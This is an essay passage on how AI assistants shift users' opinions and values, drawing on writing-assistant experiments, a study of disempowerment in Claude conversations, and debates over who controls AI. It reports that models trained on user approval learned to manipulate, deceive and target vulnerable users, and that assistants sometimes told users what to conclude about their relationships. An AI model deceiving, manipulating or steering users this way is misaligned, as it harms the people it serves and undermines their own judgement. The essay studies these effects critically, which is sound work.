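Later in 2024 Marcus Williams, Carroll and others tested the danger on actual language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Models trained on the approval of simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to target them and behaved well with everybody else. Real people may be harder to fool than simulated ones, but the result suggests that average satisfaction could hide serious harm to a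 few.

### A toy model of who moved

The effect of influence on measured alignment is easy to see in a toy model, which is the present author's own and uses invented numbers. A user's view on some question is p = 0.2 and her assistant's is a = 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1. They discuss it repeatedly, and each time she closes 10 per cent of the gap between them while the assistant stays where it is:

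p(next) = p + 0.1 × (a − p)

After one round she is at 0.26. The gap started at 0.6 and shrinks by a tenth each round, so after 20 rounds it is 0.6 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.07, and she is at about 0.73. A test comparing the assistant's view with hers would have shown them far apart at the start and would now show a close match, even though nobody has changed the assistant.

If the assistant also closes 30 per cent of the gap in each round, the two approach each other faster and both settle at 0.35. The user has moved 0.15 and the assistant 0.45, so the user has made a quarter of the total movement. In general, if the user closes a share u of the gap each round and the assistant closes a share v, the user's part of the total movement is u / (u + v).

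Even when two parties influence each other continually, as in a coupled system, there can still be a definite fact about how far each of them moved. But their final positions alone are not enough to determine it. Someone who saw only that both ended at 0.35 could not tell whether the user had started at 0.2 or at 0.9, so somebody has to record the starting points.

Some of her movement may also have had other causes. If she would have drifted from 0.2 to 0.3 anyway, because of a book or a friend, then in the first version of the model the assistant accounts for a shift of about 0.43, not 0.53. Carroll and colleagues similarly define influence as any difference between how a person's evaluations develop with the system and how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. They concede that this baseline is hard to establish in practice. It may be impossible to establish for a technology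 that nearly everyone uses.

The model leaves out the kind of change that Google Glass caused. It treats a value as a point on a fixed scale. If the meaning of the scale shifts, 0.2 in January and 0.7 in December do not measure the same thing.

### What the writing experiments measured

The experiments on slanted writing assistants come closest to testing this model in a laboratory. Jakesch and colleagues used GPT-3, which is now very old, so their results are best read as history. They randomly assigned 1,506 participants to write with an assistant that favoured social media, with one that opposed it, or alone. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone.

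The favourable assistant shifted opinions by d = 0.22 and the hostile one by d = 0.19, where d is the difference between groups divided by the spread of individual answers. Researchers conventionally call effects of about 0.2 small. The effect on what people wrote was larger, at about 0.5. Even among participants whose views the assistant contradicted, only 30 per cent noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

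GPT-3 tended to shift toward participants who argued strongly against its assigned side, so the researchers had to keep inserting hidden instructions to keep it on that side. In the model, this corresponds to keeping *a* at 0.8. An ordinary assistant without such instructions might shift more toward its user's view, as in the version of the model where both parties move.

They also didn't ask participants for their opinions beforehand, because stating an opinion might have made them stick to it. Instead they asked at the end what each person had thought before the task. These recollections had also shifted towards the assistant's side, by about 14 per cent of their spread. The shift is small, but it suggests that people don't reliably remember their earlier opinions.

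Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues later ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. According to a Particle.news summary, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, participants moved about half a point towards the assistant's view on a scale from 1 to 5, or an eighth of the range. This secondhand figure can't be compared directly with the earlier values of d.

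Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that biased AI suggestions changed participants' opinions more than ready-made arguments for the same view did, across all political leanings. If information alone had persuaded people, reading the arguments should have worked about as well. The researchers' explanation is that people who write a biased view themselves may come to hold it.

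Random assignment makes these experiments good evidence that the assistants caused the shifts, but they are much weaker evidence about values. An opinion on standardised testing, one of the topics in the later study, is not a value in the sense of a principle that guides someone across many situations. Someone who cares about fairness as much as before could change her mind about tests because she has a new belief about what is fair. Participants in the earlier experiment also spent only about six minutes on the task on average, and the shift might have disappeared within days or grown over a year of daily use.

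### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 to find out what happens outside the laboratory. Both lead authors worked at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models rate the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones. On a four-level scale, the AI ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time.

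They looked for three ways a conversation might disempower someone: by giving her false beliefs, by leading her to value judgements that are not authentically hers, or by leading her to act against her own values. They mostly measured the *potential* for this, since a transcript seldom reveals a person's values. For value judgements, potential meant that the user was handing moral questions to the assistant.

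Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements was rarer, but appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but under 1 per cent of those on software. In typical cases, users asked whether they had been wrong in an argument or whether a partner was manipulating them. The assistant called the partner "toxic" or told the user to leave, and users seldom objected.

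The researchers then looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Users had apparently adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and had acted against their values in 0.018 per cent, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case in which a user's value judgement had been distorted.

Sharma and colleagues warn against treating that last result as reassuring. Their method could detect such a case only if the user recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation. It would miss someone whose values had changed without her noticing, and the more completely an assistant had changed a person's values, the less likely the method would be to detect it.

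User ratings similarly fail to capture harm that users haven't noticed. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that users had acted or judged against their own values.

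This matters for Carroll and colleagues' argument because developers use ratings to train assistants. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested one of Anthropic's *preference models*, which score possible answers during training. They used 360 invented conversations designed to tempt an assistant into taking over a user's judgement. The share of disempowering answers did not change much when they chose the answers the model scored highest, so in this test the training signal neither encouraged disempowerment nor protected against it.

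The study can't show how anyone's values changed over time because it didn't follow users from one conversation to the next and had no comparison group. Moderate or severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the cause was the models, the users, or who chose to leave ratings. To learn about lasting values, researchers would need to record people's values, randomly give some of them an assistant, and measure everyone's values again months later, preferably after a period without the assistant, which none of these studies did.

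Followers of Verbeek might object to the word "authentic". If technologies have always helped shape people's values, there may be no untouched values for an assistant to distort. Sharma and colleagues partly anticipate this, since they regard values as something each person has to discover and do not count every change in behaviour as a harm. But much of their concern still holds despite the objection. A woman who says of her own message "it wasn't me" is comparing it with what she cared about before, and she can do that even if television and the pill helped shape those values.

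### Tests for acceptable change

If some changes in values are acceptable and others are not, people need a way to tell them apart. One proposed test is *disclosure*, which accepts an influence if the person knows about it. Verbeek agrees that it matters whether an influence is hidden, but he does not think hidden influence is always wrong. He thinks many people will mind less if a narrowed road makes drivers slow down without noticing than if a shop uses smells to make customers buy more than they intended.

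It seems reasonable to demand disclosure from companies, but disclosure is a weak test of the resulting change, because a person can know that an influence exists without knowing how far it has moved her. In the experiments on the death penalty and voting rights, participants' views shifted even when they had been told about the bias.

*Reversibility* means that she can go back. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein rely on a similar idea in their defence of *nudges*, small features of a situation that steer people's choices, such as putting salads within easier reach than fried snacks. They argue that a nudge respects freedom as long as people can ignore it. Verbeek objects that this treats opting out as the main form of criticism, when nobody can opt out of technological influence altogether. The example of the pill supports his objection, because even a woman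 who never took it lived among people whose expectations about sex and careers had changed.

Reversibility can't be a strict requirement either, because some of the best changes are hard to reverse. Someone who has learned to see her servants as equals can't easily stop, and we would think less of her if she wanted to. Being able to go back also isn't enough if the influence has removed the wish to, as with Bob, who could stop reading about conspiracies tomorrow but doesn't want to.

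This suggests asking whether the person *endorses* the change on reflection. If endorsement means only that she approves of how she turned out, the test is the same as the final-reward objective from the table, and both Bob and Alice pass. If her earlier self must approve as well, both fail, but so do many people who were raised to despise some group and later came to know better. ParetoUD is stricter still, because it requires the approval of every possible self.

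A more promising version is to ask whether she still approves of the change once she understands how it came about. Suppose a man becomes a vegetarian after his assistant shows him accurate films of slaughterhouses. Learning why he changed his mind gives him no reason to change it back. But if he learns that a soya company paid for the assistant to show him only the worst farms, he has a reason to think again. He may still decide against meat, but with better evidence. This version allows a technology to cause a change in values, as the pill did, as long as the change doesn't depend on the person not knowing how it happened.

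### When an AI system helps with the reflection

All of these tests assume that people can examine their own values, and people have begun to use AI systems for that too. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) describes studies in which people chatted for a month with an AI companion called Day. In one, the system then inferred each person's values from the conversations, and 20 participants compared the results with their own answers to a standard values questionnaire. The two were within one point of each other on about 64 per cent of the items.

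Five of the 20 participants preferred the system's portrait. Some had good reasons. One discovered that she had misread questions that the system had interpreted correctly, and another said she had picked the middle option because of Korean habits of answering surveys. But other participants found the system's written reasoning so persuasive that they immediately revised their view of themselves. Yun and colleagues regard this as automation bias, and several participants noticed it in themselves as it happened.

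With so few participants, the study can't show how common either reaction is or whether the revisions lasted. It does show that the same kind of help can correct a person's view of her values or replace it, and that she may find it hard to tell which has happened. AI assistance therefore weakens endorsement more than it weakens the other tests. If the assistant that changed her mind also helps her review the change, it may describe drift as growth, and her approval will be further evidence of its influence.

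Disclosure works little better. In another of these studies, the researchers showed 22 participants the goals and user profiles that had guided Day's side of the conversation. All of them saw the system differently afterwards, but they still spoke of what Day "wanted". And when an AI system does the disclosing, the user has to trust its account of its own influence, which is the thing in doubt.

Reversibility is the most reliable test, because part of it does not depend on anyone's reflections. A person can stop using the assistant for a month and see whether her opinions drift back, somewhat as the Dutch patient's doctors switched off his brain stimulator before asking what he wanted. If her new opinion lasts the month, that shows she no longer needs the assistant to sustain it, though it doesn't prove the opinion is a good one. She would need a record of what she thought beforehand, since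 people's memories of their old opinions can change when their opinions do.

The endorsement test can also regain some of its usefulness if the help comes from a source other than the technology. Verbeek suggests one such source for a system that monitors patients with a serious lung disease and advises them how much to exercise. The rules for using it could require regular visits to a nurse or doctor, who can help patients judge its advice and ignore it when they see fit.

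An assistant's memory could also help. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a system that remembered a user's values might be less likely to distort them, and it could tell her when she contradicted something she had said months earlier. Yun and colleagues point out that memory and personalisation would also make such a system good at persuading her, a danger they call "weaponized empathy". She could instead keep dated, handwritten notes, which would be less convenient but which no company could revise.

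## Governing and co-regulation as alternatives to control

A woman who keeps dated notes to check whether an assistant has changed her mind is trying to control its influence on her. Several writers who doubt that people and technologies are separate would suggest a different aim. Verbeek wants people to govern technology, Gutoreva and colleagues want people and AI systems to regulate each other, and some designers want users to work out alignment as they use a system. One test of these proposals is whether they still need someone who can notice a bad influence and stop it. If they do, they keep the core of human control under another name, and their value lies in what they add to it.

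### Steering and governing

Verbeek writes in his 2013 text on design that when people govern their relations with technology, "we give up the idea that we can control technology". He distinguishes governing from steering, which for him means directing technology from outside and protecting humanity against its invasions. Governing means accepting that technology has dynamics of its own and that people have only limited autonomy in dealing with it. People who govern technology try to understand how it affects people and get involved in that process, by influencing its design and by watching what their own use of it does to them.

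"Governing" and "controlling" are closer in meaning than Verbeek's contrast suggests. "Govern" comes, through Latin, from a Greek verb for steering a ship, and Wiener took "cybernetics" from the same root. A helmsman steers from on board the ship, though he can't control the wind and has to allow for the ship turning slowly. Most engineers would probably describe their work similarly, so Verbeek is giving up a kind of control that few of them claim to have.

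Verbeek takes his method from Foucault's lecture "What Is Enlightenment?". Foucault objected to what he saw as blackmail, in which anyone who questions the Enlightenment is suspected of opposing reason, democracy and science. Verbeek thinks people who blur the boundary between humans and technologies are similarly suspected of believing that anything goes. Foucault responded to the blackmail by reinterpreting Immanuel Kant, who had used critique to establish when the use of reason is legitimate. Foucault wanted critique to investigate how people came to be as they are, and to look for accidental and arbitrary limits in what they take to be necessary. This "limit attitude" suits Verbeek because he thinks nobody can judge technology from outside it.

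The assistant that helped with the letter to the city council offered text whenever its user paused for two seconds. After a year, she might take this for granted as part of writing on a computer. The limit attitude would lead her to ask why the assistant offers text when she stops to think rather than when she asks for help. Somebody chose that delay and could have chosen another, and she can question the choice even if the assistant has already affected how she writes.

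Verbeek advises ethicists to "accompany" technologies, a term he borrows from the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois. They would join the design process rather than wait to approve or reject a finished product. They would help designers anticipate how a technology will influence people, assess whether that influence is good, and sometimes deliberately build in a moral influence. To anticipate these influences, Verbeek uses Dorrestijn's map of where technologies act on a person. A turnstile acts "to the hand" by physically stopping fare-dodgers. A navigation system that beeps at a speeding driver acts "before the eye". Reliable public transport acts "behind the back" because it changes the surroundings in which people decide whether to drive.

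A team building a writing assistant would naturally focus on what appears before the eye, such as whether the suggestions are accurate and polite. Using the map, they would also consider what happens behind the user's back. For example, if half the letters a council receives were written with the same assistant, the council might mistake the assistant's tendencies for public opinion. Verbeek admits that such an analysis yields only an "educated guess", but the team can test that guess before the product is widely used.

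Accompaniment involves assessing a technology's influences, so it needs people who can notice a bad one. It also needs people who can stop one, and Verbeek says that rejecting a technology remains possible. His proposal therefore still includes human control in the ordinary sense. He adds that people should begin scrutinising a technology during its design and should also scrutinise their own standards, which the technology may have changed. Both additions improve on a final inspection by someone who assumes the technology hasn't affected her judgement.

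Verbeek's proposal to make the ethicist a companion rather than a border guard also takes away her power to refuse a technology entry. He describes her as an engaged participant who brings in perspectives that might otherwise go underrepresented, but others can ignore her. That role may be enough for a coffee machine. However, if she thinks a company should not release an AI agent that could break into other people's computers, she can stop the release only if somebody with the authority to cancel it agrees.

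### Aligning the pair

Clark argues in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* that recognising how naturally people build hybrid thinking systems should change how they see both the threats and the promises of AI, but the paper doesn't call for giving up control. On this view, mixing with machines can't itself be the threat, since people have always mixed with their tools. The threat must come from particular mixtures, so people need some way of telling good ones from bad.

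Clark earlier thought that what people find through Google fails his condition of automatic endorsement, because they evaluate it critically. Smart suspects that Clark's unease about the internet comes from how little control people have over what appears online, much of which other people put there. If so, a lack of control may be what makes a mixture of human and technology bad, and even a philosopher as relaxed about such mixtures as Clark has reason to care who controls the technology.

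Gutoreva and colleagues think researchers should assess the alignment of the person and the AI system together, rather than of the AI system alone as they usually do, because misalignment can be "a property of the human–AI system as a whole". They call a well-organised pair *symbiotic cognition*. In such a pair, the human and the AI each limit what the other does. The human sets goals, interprets the context and makes the value judgements, while the AI finds patterns and combines information on a scale no person could manage.

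They name three failures that they say are invisible to anyone who treats AI as an external agent:

- **Deskilling.** People lose abilities they no longer practise, including the ability to evaluate what the system tells them.
- **Transfer of epistemic authority.** People let the system decide what is credible. A search engine returns competing sources for its user to compare, but a chatbot gives one fluent answer, so she may feel she understands a subject while losing the means to check it.
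- **Misalignment in "System 0".** Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow deliberation (System 2). Massimo Chiriatti and others proposed the name System 0 for AI that selects and arranges information before either begins, as a news feed does. The idea still lacks direct evidence, as Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge.

A test of the model alone could miss all three failures. Doctors can lose their skill at spotting tumours while the software they use stays the same, so someone has to test the doctors too. This is the most useful idea in the position paper. But people can treat AI as external and still see these failures, as the researchers who studied slanted writing assistants did. If they had studied the writer and assistant only as a pair, they would have seen that the two agreed, but not which one had shifted towards the other.

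The same problem affects a measure that Gutoreva and colleagues suggest for how closely a person and an AI system are coupled. They propose *mutual information*, which says how much one series of choices tells an observer about another. For the person's choices X and the system's choices Y, it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where p(x, y) is how often a pair of choices occurs together, and p(x) and p(y) are how often each occurs at all. Suppose a manager and her AI system each approve half of all job applications and always agree. The mutual information is then 1 bit, the most that two yes-or-no choices can share. It is 1 bit if she copies the system, and also if the system has learned to copy her. It would even be 1 bit if she always did the opposite of what the system advised.

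Gutoreva and colleagues offer this as a measure of coupling, not of whether the coupling is good. They also propose measuring how far people's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions, which would at least identify the contrarian manager. Neither measure shows who is influencing whom.

Ziyang Guo and colleagues (2024) distinguish between relying on AI too often or too seldom and relying on it in the wrong cases. Suppose a program reads 30 out of 100 scans better than a doctor does. If she defers to it on 30 of the 100, she is deferring the right number of times. But if she picks those 30 at random, only about nine will be ones the program reads better. She needs feedback on her own past decisions to learn which scans to leave to the program, and telling her to trust it less would not teach her that.

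Gutoreva and colleagues propose design principles at several points in their paper. They want AI systems to justify their answers, signal uncertainty, show where information came from and draw on diverse sources. They also want systems to let people compare sources and to prompt them to verify an answer when the stakes are high. They think users should be able to see what the system is attending to, so that it doesn't direct their attention without their knowledge.

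These requirements are sensible, but they constrain the AI system, and someone outside the human-AI pair has to impose them. Gutoreva and colleagues address their principles to engineers and governance bodies, who decide what the system must show its user. They also want to preserve human oversight, and write that well-structured co-regulation may reduce the risks by "maintaining active human control", so their version of co-regulation still includes human control.

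They could answer that they object only to *relying* on external control. In their view, older approaches to supervising automation depend on the supervisor always being able to recover her position, which fails when the tool changes the ways of thinking she would use to supervise it. That is a good reason to protect her judgement as well as constrain the machine, but it doesn't make the pair a substitute for the supervisor. A person and a chatbot that have talked each other into a delusion may be regulating each other smoothly, and someone else has to interrupt them.

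### Alignment diaries

Designers have begun asking users what part they want to play in alignment. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) argue that developers usually fix a model's values during training and treat users as sources of data. They think people often discover what they value only when a system gets it wrong, so alignment should continue while people use the system.

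The researchers recruited 12 people from engineering, the social sciences and the humanities through their academic networks to discuss using language models as research assistants. For two weeks beforehand, participants kept a diary of moments when a model's response "didn't quite fit the situation". They noted what they had asked for, what went wrong, what they did about it and whether that worked. They then met in four groups, three of them online, for workshops of about three hours.

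Each participant described two incidents from the diary, and the group worked back from each incident to why it mattered and which values were at stake. The group then chose one kind of misalignment and rewrote it as a goal. Participants picked pictures that captured how working towards this goal should feel, and sketched interface controls. The pictures were meant to stop them from thinking only about better prompts. One participant compared using a model to herding goats, which are less obedient than sheep, and wanted clearer signals of how "rogue" a model might be.

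Most of the incidents were mundane errors, such as invented authors and quotations or broken code presented as a fix. Others were harder to classify as errors. One model returned mostly American material in response to a broad request for publications on movements against slavery. Another told a researcher that a study of lived experience was inadequate because it did not include people in the middle of a mental health crisis. Participants usually reworded the prompt, in one case angrily. One started a new session, and another did not want to learn prompting tricks.

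Arzberger and colleagues sort the roles participants imagined for themselves into four types. A *calibrator* adjusts the model, a *sensemaker* works out how it is interpreting the world, a *boundary setter* decides when not to use it, and a *community steward* helps form shared habits of use. Participants proposed controls including a map showing which countries an answer draws on, sliders for trading one value against another, and a daily limit on use. One participant asked for a button to tell the model to shut up.

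That button is a clear demand for human control. Refusing to use a model also stops its influence, and several groups treated refusal as a legitimate choice rather than a failure to make the system work. The calibrator also has to notice that something is wrong before she can adjust it. So this proposal gives control to users and adds knowledge that developers lack, since no developer could have listed in advance every study that a model might misjudge.

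But the diary can only record what its keeper notices. The woman who wrote to her council would have entered nothing about teenage loneliness, because the suggestion seemed to fit well. Arzberger and colleagues therefore learned about friction between people and models, but little about influence that participants didn't notice. Their sample was also small and unusually well equipped to spot a bad citation. Even so, many participants struggled to turn their values into interface features, and it remained unclear how anyone would use some of their designs.

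Arzberger and colleagues warn that new controls, such as sliders, could be "performative rather than effective" unless developers connect them to methods for changing a model's behaviour as it runs. They think these methods mostly exist already. For instance, a slider could shift the model's internal activity in a direction that corresponds to more cautious answers, without retraining. They add that users should not have to repair systems they did not build, and that developers remain responsible for the harm those systems do. But developers would still choose which sliders to offer and how far each one moves.

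### Who shapes whom

If a supermarket uses AI to schedule its cashiers, the cashiers and the software shape each other, since the software learns from how fast they work and they learn which days to request. This description is accurate, but it leaves out the manager who set the software to keep paid hours as low as possible. Marxist and other critics have long complained that mediation theory has this gap. In 2009, the philosopher David Kaplan warned that Verbeek's school would risk being naive about power unless it took account of political economy.

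Andrew Feenberg, whose work combines Marxism with the study of how particular technologies come about, addresses the missing role of managers. In *Critical Constructivism*, he argues that theories that reduce power to techniques, as Foucault's does, or to networks of people and things, as Latour's does, fail in the most important case, capitalism's influence on design. Verbeek draws on both Foucault and Latour. For Feenberg, capitalism is a structure that gives some people much more access than others to decisions about technology. He uses *operational autonomy* to mean managers' freedom to make those decisions without answering to the people under them, and argues that managers use this freedom to choose technologies that preserve it.

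Gutoreva and colleagues attribute deskilling to handing work to AI without enough structure, and think better design can prevent it. Feenberg, by contrast, follows a Marxist account in which factory owners introduced machines that took over the craftsman's knowledge. This made labour cheaper and easier to pace, and left workers less able to contest how the factory was run. If he is right, a company may not want to prevent deskilling, because it benefits when employees are easy to replace. Owners need not be malicious to act this way, since Feenberg stresses that, in Marx's account, competition forces them to do so or go out of business.

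Verbeek had already answered Feenberg in *Resistance is futile* (2013), objecting that Feenberg relies on a model of oppression and liberation in which power threatens people from outside. Verbeek prefers the later Foucault, for whom power is the network of relations in which people become who they are. Since nobody can step out of that network to resist it, Verbeek would replace resistance with "critical and creative accompaniment" of technological developments.

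Verbeek is right that power also works by forming what people want, and a theory that treated power only as coercion would miss the influence of a writing assistant. But it doesn't follow that resistance is futile. Factories helped form the people who organised trade unions, by bringing them together and giving them the same hours and grievances. Those people did not need a position outside industrial society to go on strike. Verbeek's limit attitude, which involves asking whether things could be different, seems to allow for strikes as well as advice to designers.

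Feenberg conceded in reply that his earlier language of dominators and oppressed had been misleading. He accepted that technologies help to form people, but he still wanted to know which groups benefit from how they do so. Both men want ordinary users to have more say in design, and they now differ mainly over how hard the people who currently make design decisions will fight to keep that power.

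In *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, Longo and Kudina (2026) respond to the charge that Verbeek's school studies a lone user with a device and ignores society. Kudina, who worked with Verbeek on the Google Glass study, and Longo try to show that the school's work was political all along. Their example is people asking ChatGPT to describe them, which seems private. Users tend to enjoy feeling seen at first, then notice that the portrait is wrong or oddly generic and begin to correct it. Some post the result online, where others judge it too. Over time, these exchanges settle into shared expectations about how people ought to present themselves.

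Longo and Kudina conclude that people can judge an algorithm politically without seeing inside it. Ride-share drivers, for example, have worked out how to exploit surge pricing without seeing the code that sets it. Longo and Kudina draw on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought that political meaning arises when people judge a common world in one another's presence. In one Reddit thread, for instance, a user remarked that "basically everyone on Reddit" fit ChatGPT's description of somebody as empathetic, thoughtful and occasionally self-critical.

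The Reddit thread answers the charge of individualism better than any argument about definitions does. Comparing notes may also partly remedy influence that a single user can't detect, because a user who might believe her own flattering portrait will notice, after reading fifty, that they are all alike. The evidence is slight, however, since Longo and Kudina rely on a handful of blog posts, press articles and published reflections, which illustrate their account but don't show how often people compare notes.

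Their defence is less effective against Feenberg. Drivers who outwit surge pricing still can't set the fare, and people who laugh at a chatbot's flattery have no say in its next version. Longo and Kudina describe the politics in their example as "compositional" rather than antagonistic, meaning that it gradually forms the standards by which people judge one another. That is one kind of power, but the company also has the power to change the chatbot for everyone at once. Longo and Kudina do recommend auditing models and data and involving the public in designing and evaluating AI, but these recommendations would have force only if someone could require them.

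### Human control by which humans?

The dispute matters for AI safety because "human control over AI" doesn't specify which humans. Suppose the company behind the writing assistant also sells classroom software that runs on phones, and tunes the assistant to oppose bans on phones in schools. Thousands of people then use it to write to their councils. The assistant does exactly what the company wants, and the company can correct it or switch it off at any time. By most definitions it is under human control, and that control is the problem. In Haraway's informatics of domination, too, the people at the top controlled the system very well.

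The user can reject a suggestion or close the program, so she controls her own use of it, provided she notices what it is doing. She can't retrain the program, but the company can, and it can also compare thousands of conversations to find a pattern that no single user would see. A state can require the company to disclose the slant or withdraw the product, though it may depend on the company for the evidence. Each of them could have control while the others lack it, so a safety policy that promises "human control" without specifying whose omits the issue people are most likely to fight over.

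A weakness of co-regulation is that a person and her AI assistant do not constrain each other equally, because a company owns the assistant. She can influence it in her own conversations, but the company sets the terms for everyone's. Gutoreva and colleagues recognise that co-regulation depends on institutions, and that people with little knowledge of AI or no means of appeal may suffer most from it. Their idea of mutual constraint still needs a rule about who may change the assistant and with whose agreement.

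The company's control may also be weaker than it looks. If Feenberg is right about competition, executives might want to make an assistant less flattering, and have the technical power to do it, but hold back because customers could leave for a rival that flatters them. Asking them to take more control would then achieve little unless a law or an agreement bound their competitors too.

Handing control to the state isn't an obvious solution either. Soviet factories had no capitalist owners, yet they treated their workers much as Western ones did. Feenberg's explanation is that the Soviet Union imported Western machines and management methods, and with them an arrangement in which managers decide and workers obey. A government that took over an AI company might likewise inherit a system built for control by a few people at the top. It would also have its own reasons to influence what citizens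 write to their councils.

Feenberg distinguishes this *control from above* from two other arrangements. In *control from below*, people choose who coordinates their work. In *collegial control*, skilled people keep much of their independence and have a formal right to advise those in charge, as teachers traditionally did in schools. The community stewards in Arzberger and colleagues' workshops had nothing close to either, because they could share prompts and experiences but had no formal say over the model.

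A hospital could go further by giving its doctors the right to examine and reject each update to the software that sorts their patients. The doctors would notice mistakes that neither the vendor nor the health ministry could see, especially if some of them regularly worked without the software. Patients might reasonably want seats on the committee that reviews updates, since doctors could also use their veto to protect habits that suit themselves.
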